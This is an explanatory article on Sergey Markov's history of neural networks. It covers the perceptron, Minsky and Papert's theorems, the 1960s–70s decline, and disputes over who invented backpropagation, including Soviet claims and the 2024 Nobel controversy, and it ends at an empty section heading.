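# Sergey Markov's history of neural networks: the perceptron, the AI winters and backpropagation

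## Who is Sergey Markov, and where is this history told?

Artificial neural networks are computing systems made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. They learn tasks from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that somebody wrote. Today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition systems use them. Research on neural networks began in the 1940s and has alternated between bursts of enthusiasm and long periods of neglect. People still argue about why the neglect happened and who deserves credit for the ideas that ended it. Sergey Markov, a Russian AI developer and populariser of science, has told this history in a long Russian-language book, «Охота на электроовец. Большая книга искусственного интеллекта» ("The Hunt for Electric Sheep: The Big Book of Artificial Intelligence"), and in lectures and interviews.

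### From chess to chatbots

Markov, also spelled Markoff, wrote the chess program SmarThink. It won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics, in 2005. It came third in the Commonwealth championship in 2008, and Markov was still releasing new versions in January 2018. He also founded XX2 ВЕК ("22nd Century"), a popular-science website.

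By 2018 his day job was in speech technology. In *AI for doctors*, a lecture on medical uses of AI, Markov (2018) said his employer had held about 250,000 telephone conversations a day since 2013 and kept the recordings, which made a very large archive for training software on how people talk. His team was building an automated call-centre operator that followed a script with 50 or 60 states. Markov said it cost a quarter as much as a human operator, even one earning 15,000 roubles a month in provincial Russia.

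Another project tried to estimate people's ages from the way they move. It used data from NHANES, a public American health survey, in which 10,000 people each had a week of motion-sensor readings, one per minute (10,080 in total per person). The model's estimates correlated with calendar age at about 0.82. The team had hoped it would detect biological ageing, because a standard curve relating age to mortality would then have turned its output into an estimate of each person's risk of dying. But people's movements also reflect their calendar age, since they start school, go to college and retire at particular ages. So the team trained a second model directly on the survey's record of deaths. It predicted death within the following year only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.16. Markov reports the disappointment as readily as the success, which counts in the lecture's favour as a source.

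As of December 2025, Markov was director for the development of AI technologies at Sberbank, the Russian bank, according to the introduction to *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems", 2025), an interview in the Belarusian science journal Наука и инновации. The post put him in charge of research on the chatbot GigaChat, the image generator Kandinsky and the music model SymFormer. Kandinsky began in 2021 as an answer to DALL-E, OpenAI's program for making pictures from text. The first attempt was a tiny model called ruDALL-E Malevich, and the second was ruDALL-E Kandinsky. Markov, who writes about who invented what, also claims a first for his own team. He says its model Malvina could edit a picture on written instructions while leaving the rest of the image stable before Google's similar Nano Banana could. In support he says that ChatGPT cannot be made to edit a picture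 and leave people's faces unchanged, but he gives no dates that would show who came first.

Markov also takes positions on AI policy. In the interview he says a law regulating "artificial intelligence" would sound silly if the term were replaced with "matrix multiplication", though he grants that the analogy is inexact. He thinks the European Union is harming itself with its AI Act, and he sees promise in the Russian arrangement, in which industry bodies set standards for their members. He rejects as impossible the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves until people can no longer control them, and he considers a deliberate halt to technical progress extremely dangerous. He worries instead about more mundane harms, such as the British Post Office affair, in which a defective computer system reported cash shortfalls at branches and staff had to make up the money. Some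 lost their jobs and some went to prison. He suggests transparent algorithms, checks on data and a way for people to appeal against automated decisions.

Markov builds neural networks for a living and rules out another AI winter (a period of reduced funding and interest), so he has some stake in finding that the earlier winters were mild. He does treat the popular talk of AI "winters and springs" with irony. But his reason is that researchers got a good deal done in the 1970s, a factual claim whose truth doesn't depend on who employs him.

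### The book, the lecture and the interview

The book is the long version of the history, but all the views attributed to Markov here come from the two shorter texts, the 2018 lecture and the 2025 interview.

The lecture is for people who are interested in medicine and have no background in computing. Markov covers neural networks near the beginning, before turning to cancer treatment, hospital robots and artificial vision. He builds the story around bionics, the practice of borrowing engineering solutions from nature. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds' wings to design a flying machine, but the aeroplanes that were eventually built did not flap their wings. Markov thinks neural networks have followed the same course, with biology supplying the first working model and engineers then moving away from it.

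The history therefore includes an unusual amount of physiology. Markov discusses Louis Lapicque, who studied the nerves of frogs' legs at the start of the twentieth century and produced an early mathematical model of a nerve cell. He discusses at greater length Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who in the 1950s measured signals in squid nerve fibres, which are large enough to study easily. Their work leads to spiking neural networks, a separate branch of research that imitates the pulses of real nerve cells. The networks behind today's AI descend from a much cruder model, which Markov tells the audience has almost nothing to do with how nervous tissue works. He also cautions that squid are very distant relatives of mammals, so not every conclusion from their nerves applies to rats or humans.

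He is less careful with dates. In 2018 he said that convolutional networks, which are well suited to images, dated from around the turn of the millennium, but in 2025 he placed the first of them in the 1970s. The lecture is available in English only as a rough translation of a spoken talk, which may explain some slips but probably not a discrepancy of two decades or more. Markov often names researchers but seldom their papers, and he refers listeners to his website for the sources. The interview is mostly about current AI, and he discusses history only in one answer, about whether the present boom might end as earlier ones did.

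Neither text mentions Soviet research on neural networks, which a Russian audience might expect because Russian university courses include some. A timeline in *Искусственные нейронные сети* ("Artificial Neural Networks"), an undated set of lecture slides from Southern Federal University, lists the American Paul Werbos and the Soviet researcher A. I. Galushkin as simultaneous inventors of an algorithm in 1974. The researchers Markov focuses on in the 1970s are at the Stanford Research Institute in California.

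### Neurons, weights, layers and training

A nerve cell collects signals through short branches, the dendrites, and sends a signal along one long fibre, the axon. The axon of one cell meets a dendrite of another at a synapse, where chemicals alter the signal as it crosses. Markov simplifies this to a device that adds up weighted signals.

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, x₁ to xₙ. It multiplies each one by a weight, a number that sets how strongly that input affects the neuron, and adds up the results:

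w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the sum reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, which means it outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. An input with a negative weight counts against firing. Suppose there are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both have a weight of 1. With a threshold of 2, the neuron outputs 1 only when both inputs are on, so it computes logical AND. With a threshold of 1, it computes OR. In Markov's version, the neuron fires whenever the sum is greater than zero. This version can still compute both operations, because an extra input that is always on can replace the threshold. If that input has a weight of −1.5, the neuron computes AND, and if it has a weight of −0.5, the neuron computes OR.

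The same formula can sort things into two classes. Serious Science's *Artificial Neural Networks* explains that the artificial neuron turned out to be identical to an existing tool, the linear classifier, and gives the example of a bank dividing clients into those who are creditworthy and those who are not. If the bank looks at only income and debt, each client is a point on a graph. The points where the weighted sum equals the threshold form a straight line, and the neuron outputs 1 for clients on one side and 0 for those on the other. Changing the weights tilts the line, and changing the threshold shifts it. Two classes are linearly separable if a single straight line can divide them, or a flat surface when there are more features. Many classes are not linearly separable, and a single neuron cannot sort those without mistakes.

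This is why researchers became interested in combining neurons. A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. Layers between the network's input and its output are called hidden layers. Markov describes deciding which neurons to connect as one of the curses of the field in the 1970s. The brain does not connect every neuron to every other. He gives figures of 86 billion neurons in the brain and roughly 150 trillion synapses in the cortex, whereas connecting every neuron to every other would take more than seven billion trillion synapses. Markov compares the solution to a Lego set. An engineer defines each layer by a repeating pattern, such as each neuron feeding exactly four neurons in the next layer, and then assembles a network from these layers.

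Training is the adjustment of a network's weights using examples. The first artificial networks were not trained, because their connections were fixed. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt started from the observation that connections in the brain strengthen and weaken with experience, according to the University of Houston's *Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron*. In the usual modern procedure, a program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One of Markov's examples is a network that colours black-and-white photographs. Nobody has to label the training pictures, because engineers strip the colour from a large number of colour photographs and use the originals as the right answers. The trained network gives skin and cocks' combs plausible colours because those colours vary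 little. It also coloured a red handbag brown, which was plausible but wrong.

The output of the neuron described above jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Markov remarks that such networks are inconvenient to teach, and that researchers later replaced the jump with a smooth curve. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the weighted sum. If z rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a neuron with a threshold of zero outputs 1 both times, but the logistic output rises from about 0.62 to about 0.65. Because small changes now affect the output, one can calculate how much the error would change with a slight change in each weight. The list of those numbers is the gradient, and backpropagation is an efficient way to compute it for a network with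 hidden layers.

### Connectionism and symbolic AI

Connectionism is the approach of building intelligence from networks like these. Its old rival, symbolic AI, uses explicit symbols and rules. A symbolic program for medical diagnosis might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and this kind of rash, suspect measles", and a procedure for chaining such rules into a conclusion. A connectionist program would contain a large collection of weights, and probably nobody could say which one represents the rash.

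The two approaches have opposite strengths and weaknesses. People can read a rule, dispute it and correct it without touching the rest, but they have to know the rule first, and nobody has managed to write down how to tell a dog from a cat given only the brightness of each dot in a photograph. A network can learn that from examples, but what it learns depends on the examples. In the 2025 interview, Markov cites the work of Joy Buolamwini, an American researcher whose tests found face-recognition systems markedly less accurate on dark-skinned people than on light-skinned people, and less accurate on women than on men. No line of code expressed this bias, so it couldn't be removed by deleting one. Markov blames unbalanced training data.

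Programs often combine neural networks with symbolic AI. One of Markov's examples of recent progress in 2018 was AlphaZero, a neural-network program that beat Stockfish, then the strongest chess program in the world. Stockfish at the time judged positions with formulas written by people, while AlphaZero used a network trained by playing against itself. But both searched ahead through possible moves, which is a classic technique of symbolic AI. The call-centre robot was arguably a hybrid too, since it combined speech recognition with a hand-made script.

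Markov defines AI as any system that automates a task people traditionally solve with their intelligence, which includes both neural networks and rule-based programs. A calculator also qualifies, and he admits that where to draw the line is a matter of taste. He credits this approach to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who he says was defining the term "artificial intelligence". That cannot be quite right, because Turing died in 1954 and the term came into use with a 1955 research proposal.

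### Five dates

The conventional history of neural networks centres on a few dates. In 1943 the neuropsychologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", which contained the first artificial neuron. Соколинский (2023) starts from this paper in *История нейронных сетей и глубокого обучения* ("History of Neural Networks and Deep Learning"), a lecture for students at South Ural State University. In 1957 Rosenblatt began work on the perceptron, a family of trainable networks for recognising patterns. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, set out mathematically what such machines could not do. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known. In 2012 a network with many layers won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which set off the boom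 in deep learning.

Markov's lecture fits this outline only roughly. He puts McCulloch and Pitts in the late 1940s and the ImageNet result in 2011, and he mentions backpropagation without a date or an inventor. The largest difference concerns Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. In the Southern Federal University slides, interest in neural networks drops sharply after the book appears. In 2018, Markov dated the collapse of hopes for AI to the late 1970s, and he does not mention the book in the lecture or the interview.

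## Why did the perceptron rise and fall?

Markov explains the decline in a single answer in the Наука и инновации interview, and he blames nobody. He says the 1970s were only partly a "winter", because society turned its attention to other fields but research continued. His main example is the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where he says a team built on the success of an earlier programme, MINOS, and did advanced work on speech recognition, dialogue and robot control. MINOS was a trainable network much like the perceptron, so its fate is a fair test of his view.

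### From fixed wiring to learning

The neuron that McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943 was simpler than the weighted kind. Its inputs are either 0 or 1, and each one either excites or inhibits. A single active inhibiting input stops the neuron from firing, however many exciting inputs are active. Like the weighted neuron, it can compute AND and OR. With a threshold of 0 and one inhibiting input, it also computes NOT, because it fires unless that input is on. Any logical function is a combination of AND, OR and NOT, so a network of these neurons can compute it. But a person has to work out the wiring each time.

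Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would find its own settings. The fullest account of what followed is by a sociologist of science: Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drew on technical papers, press reports and interviews with many of the participants. Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I perceptron at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo towards the end of the 1950s, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It had three kinds of unit:

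- 400 sensory units, which were light sensors arranged as an artificial retina.
- 512 association units, each of which added up signals from some of the sensors and fired if the total reached a threshold. These connections were fixed and mostly random.
- Eight response units, which added up the signals from association units and gave the machine's answer. Only the weights on these connections could change.

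The random wiring was deliberate. Some brain researchers at the time believed that the fine structure of nerve connections was statistical, and Rosenblatt also wanted to show that a perceptron, unlike an ordinary computer, needed no precise wiring plan.

To train the machine, an operator shows it a pattern and compares each response unit's output, y, with the right answer, t. Every weight on that unit then changes by the same rule:

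new w = w + η(t − y)x

Here x is the signal arriving through that connection and η is a positive number that sets the size of the correction. If the answer is right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the weights on its active inputs go up, and if it fired when it shouldn't have, they go down. The weights on inactive inputs stay the same because x is zero. The threshold moves the opposite way from the weights on active inputs, because a lower threshold makes firing easier.

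Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn OR. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, η is 1, and the trainer goes through the four possible inputs in order, again and again. The unit makes five mistakes:

| Inputs | Weighted sum | Threshold | Output | Right answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Threshold rises to 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | w₂ rises to 1, threshold falls to 0 |
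| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Threshold rises to 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ rises to 1, threshold falls to 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Threshold rises to 1 |

After that it gets all four cases right. Both weights and the threshold are 1, as they would be if a person had designed an OR unit by hand.

Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that if some setting of the adjustable weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights, as long as every example keeps coming back. If no such setting exists, the weights never stop changing. The theorem does not guarantee correct answers on examples outside the training set. A later proof by the mathematician Albert Novikoff set an upper limit on the number of corrections, which depends on the width of the gap between the two classes.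 For OR the limit is 27.

Even so, it impressed people. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that he hadn't believed Rosenblatt's claim at first, and that he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing the theorem. (Olazaran is better on the people than on the mathematics here. He calls it computationally intractable to find out whether a single layer of adjustable weights can perform a given classification, but a standard method, linear programming, settles this efficiently for any given list of examples.)

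Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, two engineers at Stanford University, published a different rule in the same year for a device they named the adaline. Their rule replaces y in the formula with the raw weighted sum, before the threshold turns it into a 0 or a 1. The correction therefore grows with the size of the error, whereas Rosenblatt's rule treats all mistakes alike. Backpropagation later grew out of the Widrow–Hoff rule.

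### What one unit cannot do

Exclusive or, or XOR, is the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. No threshold unit that takes just those two inputs can compute it. Write θ for the threshold, and go through the four cases:

- With both inputs off, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so θ must be above 0.
- With only the first input on, it must fire, so w₁ must be at least θ.
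- With only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ must be at least θ.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ must be below θ.

Adding the middle two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ of at least 2θ, which is more than θ because θ is positive. That contradicts the last condition. On a graph, the two points where the answer is 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

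One hidden layer solves the problem. One hidden unit computes OR and another computes AND. The output unit has a threshold of 1, with a weight of 1 on the OR unit and −1 on the AND unit. When exactly one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. When both are on, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and does not fire.

None of this would have shocked a specialist in 1969, since McCulloch and Pitts had shown a quarter of a century earlier that networks could compute any logical function. Rosenblatt's full perceptron could also compute XOR if one of its association units happened to act as an AND unit for the two relevant sensors. In the popular story, Minsky and Papert discovered that perceptrons can't compute XOR and everyone left the field, but that finding would have been nearly trivial.

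A perceptron is attractive because it combines many small pieces of evidence, each from an association unit that receives input from a small part of the picture. Minsky and Papert proved results about which patterns such a machine could recognise if each association unit took input from only a few points of the retina but could compute any function of those points.

One of their examples was parity, the question of whether the number of lit points is odd. Suppose a perceptron computes parity on a retina of n points, and no association unit takes input from more than k of them. Shuffling the points doesn't change the right answer, so the response unit's weighted sum, averaged over all shuffles, still gives right answers. That average depends only on m, the number of lit points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer flips at every step, so the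 polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n, and at least one association unit must take input from the entire retina. On the Mark I, that unit would need wires to all 400 sensors. XOR is the case where n is 2.

Their other famous example was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. A figure might have three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining either the top two or the bottom two. It is in one piece if the two strokes join different pairs; otherwise one line is left over. An association unit that covers only a small patch can't take in both ends, so the total is a contribution from the left plus a contribution from the right (plus a constant for the middle). This is XOR again, with the strokes as inputs, and it leads to the same contradiction. Minsky and Papert also proved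 a stronger result. Even when units can take input from points scattered anywhere on the retina, the number of points that some unit must cover grows without limit as the retina gets bigger. They said this proof took them many months.

These theorems are about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", and described testing this judgment as an important research problem. The judgment was wrong, but nobody at the time had a good way to show it.

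### The decline before the book

Minsky and Papert's book, published in 1969, probably did not end the first wave of research. Olazaran finds that two of the three main American projects, Widrow's at Stanford University and MINOS, were already in deepening crisis by the mid-1960s.

The perceptron fell partly for technical reasons. Rosenblatt himself pointed out in 1958, and again in 1962, that it grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on the retina and ignored their shape. It could learn to tell squares from triangles if they all appeared in nearly the same place. It failed if they appeared at random on the left or the right, because a square on the left overlaps more with a triangle on the left than with a square on the right.

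A network with several trainable layers might have done better, and all three groups worked on how to train one. The difficulty was working out which hidden unit caused a wrong answer. Rosenblatt's rule needs a right answer for each unit it corrects, and nobody knows the right answer for a hidden unit. Widrow's group partly solved this with the madaline, which trained a set of adalines but combined their outputs by a fixed majority vote that was not trained. When the vote was wrong, the trainer corrected the adaline whose sum was closest to its threshold, since that one needed the smallest change.

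The hardware was also cumbersome. Each adjustable weight in the Mark I was a variable resistor with its own electric motor, and the machine filled a room. Widrow's group replaced the motors with memistors, electroplating cells about a centimetre long, and the SRI researchers used magnetic cores. These changes made bigger networks more practical but did not help with the training problem, so hardware was probably a secondary cause of the perceptron's decline.

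The Office of Naval Research also publicized the perceptron, presenting it at a press event in Washington in July 1958. The Mark I did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it 100 squares, each on the left or the right of a field. It gave the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A few days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces. Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

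Rosenblatt seems to have oversold the perceptron, but there is reason to doubt that hype brought the field down. Many short histories say that he oversold it and that the backlash was deserved. Olazaran rejects this because Rosenblatt was open about the machine's limitations in technical papers, but Rosenblatt also wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". If exaggeration were enough to end a research programme, it should have ended symbolic AI too. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an equally breathless article about Shakey, SRI's mobile robot and a product of symbolic AI. It quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, a quotation that Minsky denied. Charles Rosen, who had led the MINOS project, told Olazaran that the article contained a lot of rubbish and brought the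 group a good deal of notoriety. Olazaran thinks it helped them get money.

By then, though, symbolic AI had the prestige and the larger backers. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the most important early collection of AI papers, left out neural networks and called progress in that field "barely discernible". According to KubeDojo's *Chapter 17*, an online history, the Navy official Marvin Denicoff said his office funded Rosenblatt on a smaller scale than ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded symbolic AI. Minsky and Rosenblatt, who had attended the same high school in the Bronx, argued in public at conferences. Minsky and Papert began work on their book around 1963, and both later acknowledged that money was one motive. Minsky recalled that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" when the existing ones were going nowhere. Papert admitted to "some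 hostility in the energy behind the research".

Papert rejected the role of villain, though. In Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he mocks the standard history as a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, born to the science of cybernetics. He has a point, but the standard history isn't wholly false. *Perceptrons* was the final push, but its arguments had been circulating for years before it came out, and the early neural network researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that those arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s.

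There are two reasons to be cautious about this reconstruction. Olazaran interviewed people around 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and the losers of the 1960s had good reason to remember an injustice. He also starts from the theory that technical superiority never settles a scientific controversy by itself, so he was bound to find rhetoric and alliances. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official verdict that researchers had to abandon neural networks resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. That may well explain why people took the theorems to discredit all neural networks, including kinds that the theorems didn't cover. It explains less well why Widrow, who had no stake in symbolic AI, gave up too. Widrow's group found that its methods worked very well in adaptive filters and antennas, and moved to that work. Afterwards it quietly changed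 the meaning of "adaline" from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element". If the group had known how to train several layers, it would have had a much better reason to stay with neural networks.

### One winter or two?

The MINOS researchers also left the field, which weakens Markov's example. He is right that SRI was productive in the 1970s and that the work had roots in the MINOS team. But when MINOS ended, the team took up robotics within the symbolic approach and built Shakey, and their neural network research largely stopped. Markov's other example, the first convolutional networks, is stronger because that was neural network research. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima, who was not part of the American dispute over funding, described one in 1979.

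Markov also treats two winters as one, though it is more useful to separate them. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's academic research, that AI had fallen far short of its promises. His main objection was that programs that searched through possibilities could handle toy problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of combinations grows explosively. Britain cut its support for most AI research, and ARPA reduced some of its own spending in the following years. The cuts mainly affected work on symbolic programs and robots. Neural network research had already shrunk. Its decline had begun about a decade earlier, while symbolic AI was growing, and Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident in 1971. Markov's explanation that attention moved elsewhere fits the 1960s reasonably well, since money and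 talent went from neural networks to symbolic AI. It fits the years after Lighthill's report less well, because funders were then losing patience with symbolic AI.

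## Who invented backpropagation, and what brought neural networks back?

The perceptron groups of the 1960s had no good way to correct a hidden unit. Backpropagation provides one, but Markov mentions it only briefly. He said in 2018 that people had learned to train networks "more or less normally", "especially with the advent of the error back propagation ...". In the 2025 interview in Наука и инновации, he puts the mathematical school first among Russia's advantages in AI, but he doesn't side with Soviet researchers or anyone else in the long argument about who deserves credit for backpropagation.

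### Working backwards

Take a chain of two units that only multiply. The input x is 1. The first unit multiplies it by w₁ = 0.5 and passes on h = 0.5. The second multiplies h by w₂ = 2, so the output y is 1. Suppose the right answer is 0. A common measure of error is half the square of the difference, which here is ½y² = 0.5. To find out how each weight affects the error, start at the output and go back:

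- A small rise in y raises the error y times as much. Since y is 1, the error signal at the output is 1.
- A small rise in w₂ raises y by h times as much, so the gradient for w₂ is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- A small rise in h raises y by w₂ times as much, so the error signal at the first unit is 1 × 2 = 2.
- A small rise in w₁ raises h by x times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is 2 × 1 = 2.

Both gradients are positive, so both weights should go down. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and w₂ falls from 2 to 1.95. The output becomes 0.3 × 1.95 = 0.585, and the error drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. The error signal from the second unit was enough to adjust the first unit's weight without knowing the right answer for the first unit.

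In a bigger network, a hidden unit that feeds several others receives an error signal from each, multiplied by the weight of the connection, and adds these signals together. If the unit's output follows a curve, the calculation also multiplies the sum by the curve's slope. A threshold unit's output is flat on either side of the threshold, so the slope there is zero and multiplying by it would reduce the signal to zero.

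One could find the same gradient by changing each weight slightly in turn and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs for a single correction. Backpropagation finds all million numbers with about as much computation as a few runs, because it works out each unit's error signal once and reuses it for everything earlier in the network.

Backpropagation has no counterpart to Rosenblatt's convergence theorem. Training can stop at a local minimum instead of reaching the lowest possible error, and Minsky and Papert pressed this objection when they reissued their book in 1988. In practice, the problem has mattered much less than people feared.

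### Flight paths, rounding errors and family trees

People who argue about who invented backpropagation often have different achievements in mind. No single person did all the work of deriving an efficient way to compute the gradient, applying it to neural networks, and showing that hidden units trained this way learn something useful. Several people also rediscovered the method without knowing of the earlier work.

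The calculation came from aerospace engineering. Around 1960 the American engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson were looking for the best flight paths for aircraft and rockets. Steering in the first minute affects every later minute, much as a weight in an early layer affects every later layer. Kelley and Bryson worked back from the end of the flight to find how a small change at each moment would alter the result. But their methods went back one stage at a time and did not take advantage of the fact that most networks lack many of the possible connections.

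Seppo Linnainmaa removed that restriction in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He wanted to know how the rounding errors a computer makes at each step add up in the final answer. His procedure finds the effect of every step in one backward pass, for any program made of smooth operations. Today's software for training neural networks does essentially the same thing. Linnainmaa has the best claim to inventing the efficient method in its general form, but his thesis did not discuss neural networks.

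In 1967 the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari proposed training networks with hidden units by following the gradient after each example. Before *Perceptrons* came out, his student Saito trained a five-layer network, with two adjustable layers, on classes that are not linearly separable. But Amari did not publish the general backward procedure that computes the gradient efficiently in a network of any depth.

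Paul Werbos brought the backward calculation and neural networks together. His 1974 Harvard thesis presented the calculation as a tool for the social sciences and applied it to a model of nationalism. Werbos later recalled telling Minsky in the early 1970s that the method could train several layers if the neurons had smooth outputs. By his account, Minsky replied that everybody knew neurons were all-or-nothing. It is fair to credit Werbos with the method in 1974, but its published use on neural networks is better dated to 1982, when he published a clear application.

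David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France each published a version of backpropagation in 1985, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams followed in 1986. According to *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the term first appeared in the 1986 work, but Rosenblatt had already written of "back-propagating" error corrections in 1962. However, his procedure did not compute a gradient.

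The 1986 paper in *Nature* stands out for its experiment. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to name the relatives who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality, generation or branch of the family. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the other four right. The researchers then looked at the six hidden units that received the person's identity. Without being programmed to do so, one unit mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

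### The Soviet claims

Galushkin's supporters rank him equally with Werbos, as the Southern Federal University slides do. Ясницкий (2019) made the broader case for Soviet priority in *О приоритете Советской науки в области нейроинформатики* ("On the Priority of Soviet Science in Neuroinformatics"), an article in Galushkin's memory.

Galushkin's 1974 book, «Синтез многослойных систем распознавания образов» ("Synthesis of Multilayer Pattern Recognition Systems"), deals with training multilayer networks by gradient methods. Its subject is closer to modern neural networks than that of Werbos's thesis. But Galushkin would deserve equal credit for backpropagation only if the book contains equations that compute each layer's error signal from those of the layer after it. A one-line entry in a timeline isn't enough to establish that, and a memorial article is not the most neutral source. It is safer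 to say only that Galushkin was working on gradient training for multilayer networks by 1974.

S. I. Bartsev and V. A. Okhonin, two researchers in Krasnoyarsk, have a stronger claim to independent discovery. In a Russian-language preprint from 1986, the same year as the *Nature* paper, they derived the gradient by pairing a network with a second, "dual" network that carries signals in the opposite direction. Few people abroad noticed the preprint.

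Perhaps the most impressive Soviet work of the period did without backpropagation altogether. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Kyiv, published a way to build networks layer by layer. In the standard version, which Ivakhnenko called the group method of data handling, each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and computes:

a + bu + cv + du² + ev² + fuv

Ordinary regression finds the six coefficients that bring each unit's output closest to the right answer. Each pair of inputs gives one candidate unit, so ten inputs give 45. The researcher tests these units on fresh data, discards the poor ones and feeds the outputs of the rest into the next layer, stopping when another layer no longer helps. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

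That is deep learning in the plain sense of training a network with many layers. Every unit is trained directly on the final answer, so there is no need to work out a hidden unit's contribution to the error. But an early layer never changes once it is in place, however badly it suits the later ones, whereas backpropagation adjusts all the layers together. Ivakhnenko's units are more capable than Rosenblatt's. A single unit can compute XOR, with coefficients of 1 on u, 1 on v, −2 on uv and zero elsewhere.

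### Schmidhuber, Hinton and the Nobel Prize

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has campaigned for more than a decade for these neglected researchers to get credit. In a 2015 review of deep learning in *Nature*, LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote that several groups had discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and they cited Werbos. Schmidhuber objected that they had left out Linnainmaa and Ivakhnenko. He argues that credit belongs to whoever publishes first, and that people who rediscover something should say so once they find out.

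Hinton replied in 2020, after Schmidhuber had criticised another award to him, that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields had, and that he, Rumelhart and Williams hadn't known the history when they first published. Hinton did claim to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he said had made it popular.

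Schmidhuber and Hinton disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests. Schmidhuber is right about who derived the method, and a missing citation is a fault even when it is unintentional. But Hinton is right that a Finnish thesis on rounding errors did not lead anyone to train neural networks. Schmidhuber's best counterexample is Saito's experiment, because that network also had to form an internal representation. However, the experiment had little influence outside Japan, and influence is a large part of Hinton's claim. Both men have a stake in the dispute. Schmidhuber's laboratory has a prominent place in the history he tells, and LeCun told the New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber claims credit he doesn't deserve.

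The quarrel resumed in October 2024, when John Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, mainly for work other than backpropagation. Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns and can recover a whole one from a fragment. A quantity resembling physical energy never rises when a unit updates, so the network settles into a stable state. In 1985, Hinton, David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski extended Hopfield's network to the Boltzmann machine, which adds hidden units and random firing governed by a formula from the physics of heat.

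Schmidhuber called the award "A Nobel Prize for Plagiarism". He argued that Amari had published essentially the same network in 1972, before Hopfield, and that the laureates had built on the work of Amari and Ivakhnenko without crediting them. The usual defence of Hopfield is that his energy argument made the network's behaviour easy to understand and drew many physicists into the field. That is a good reason to honour Hopfield, but it doesn't justify passing over Amari, who was alive and could have been named as a third laureate.

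Russian commentators also asked whether the work was physics at all. Веденеева, in *Нарушение завещания Нобеля* ("A Violation of Nobel's Will"), introduced an interview with the Moscow lecturer Roman Dushkin by saying the prize had gone to an openly mathematical discovery. Доленко (2026), in *Нобелевская премия по физике 2024*, a talk at Moscow State University, asked why the prize had gone to people who weren't physicists, and offered the physical principles behind machine learning as an answer. Hopfield did train as a physicist, though Hinton trained as a psychologist. A prize for the 1986 work could not have included Rumelhart, who died in 2011, because, as Доленко notes, the Nobel cannot go to the dead.

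### Why the revival took so long

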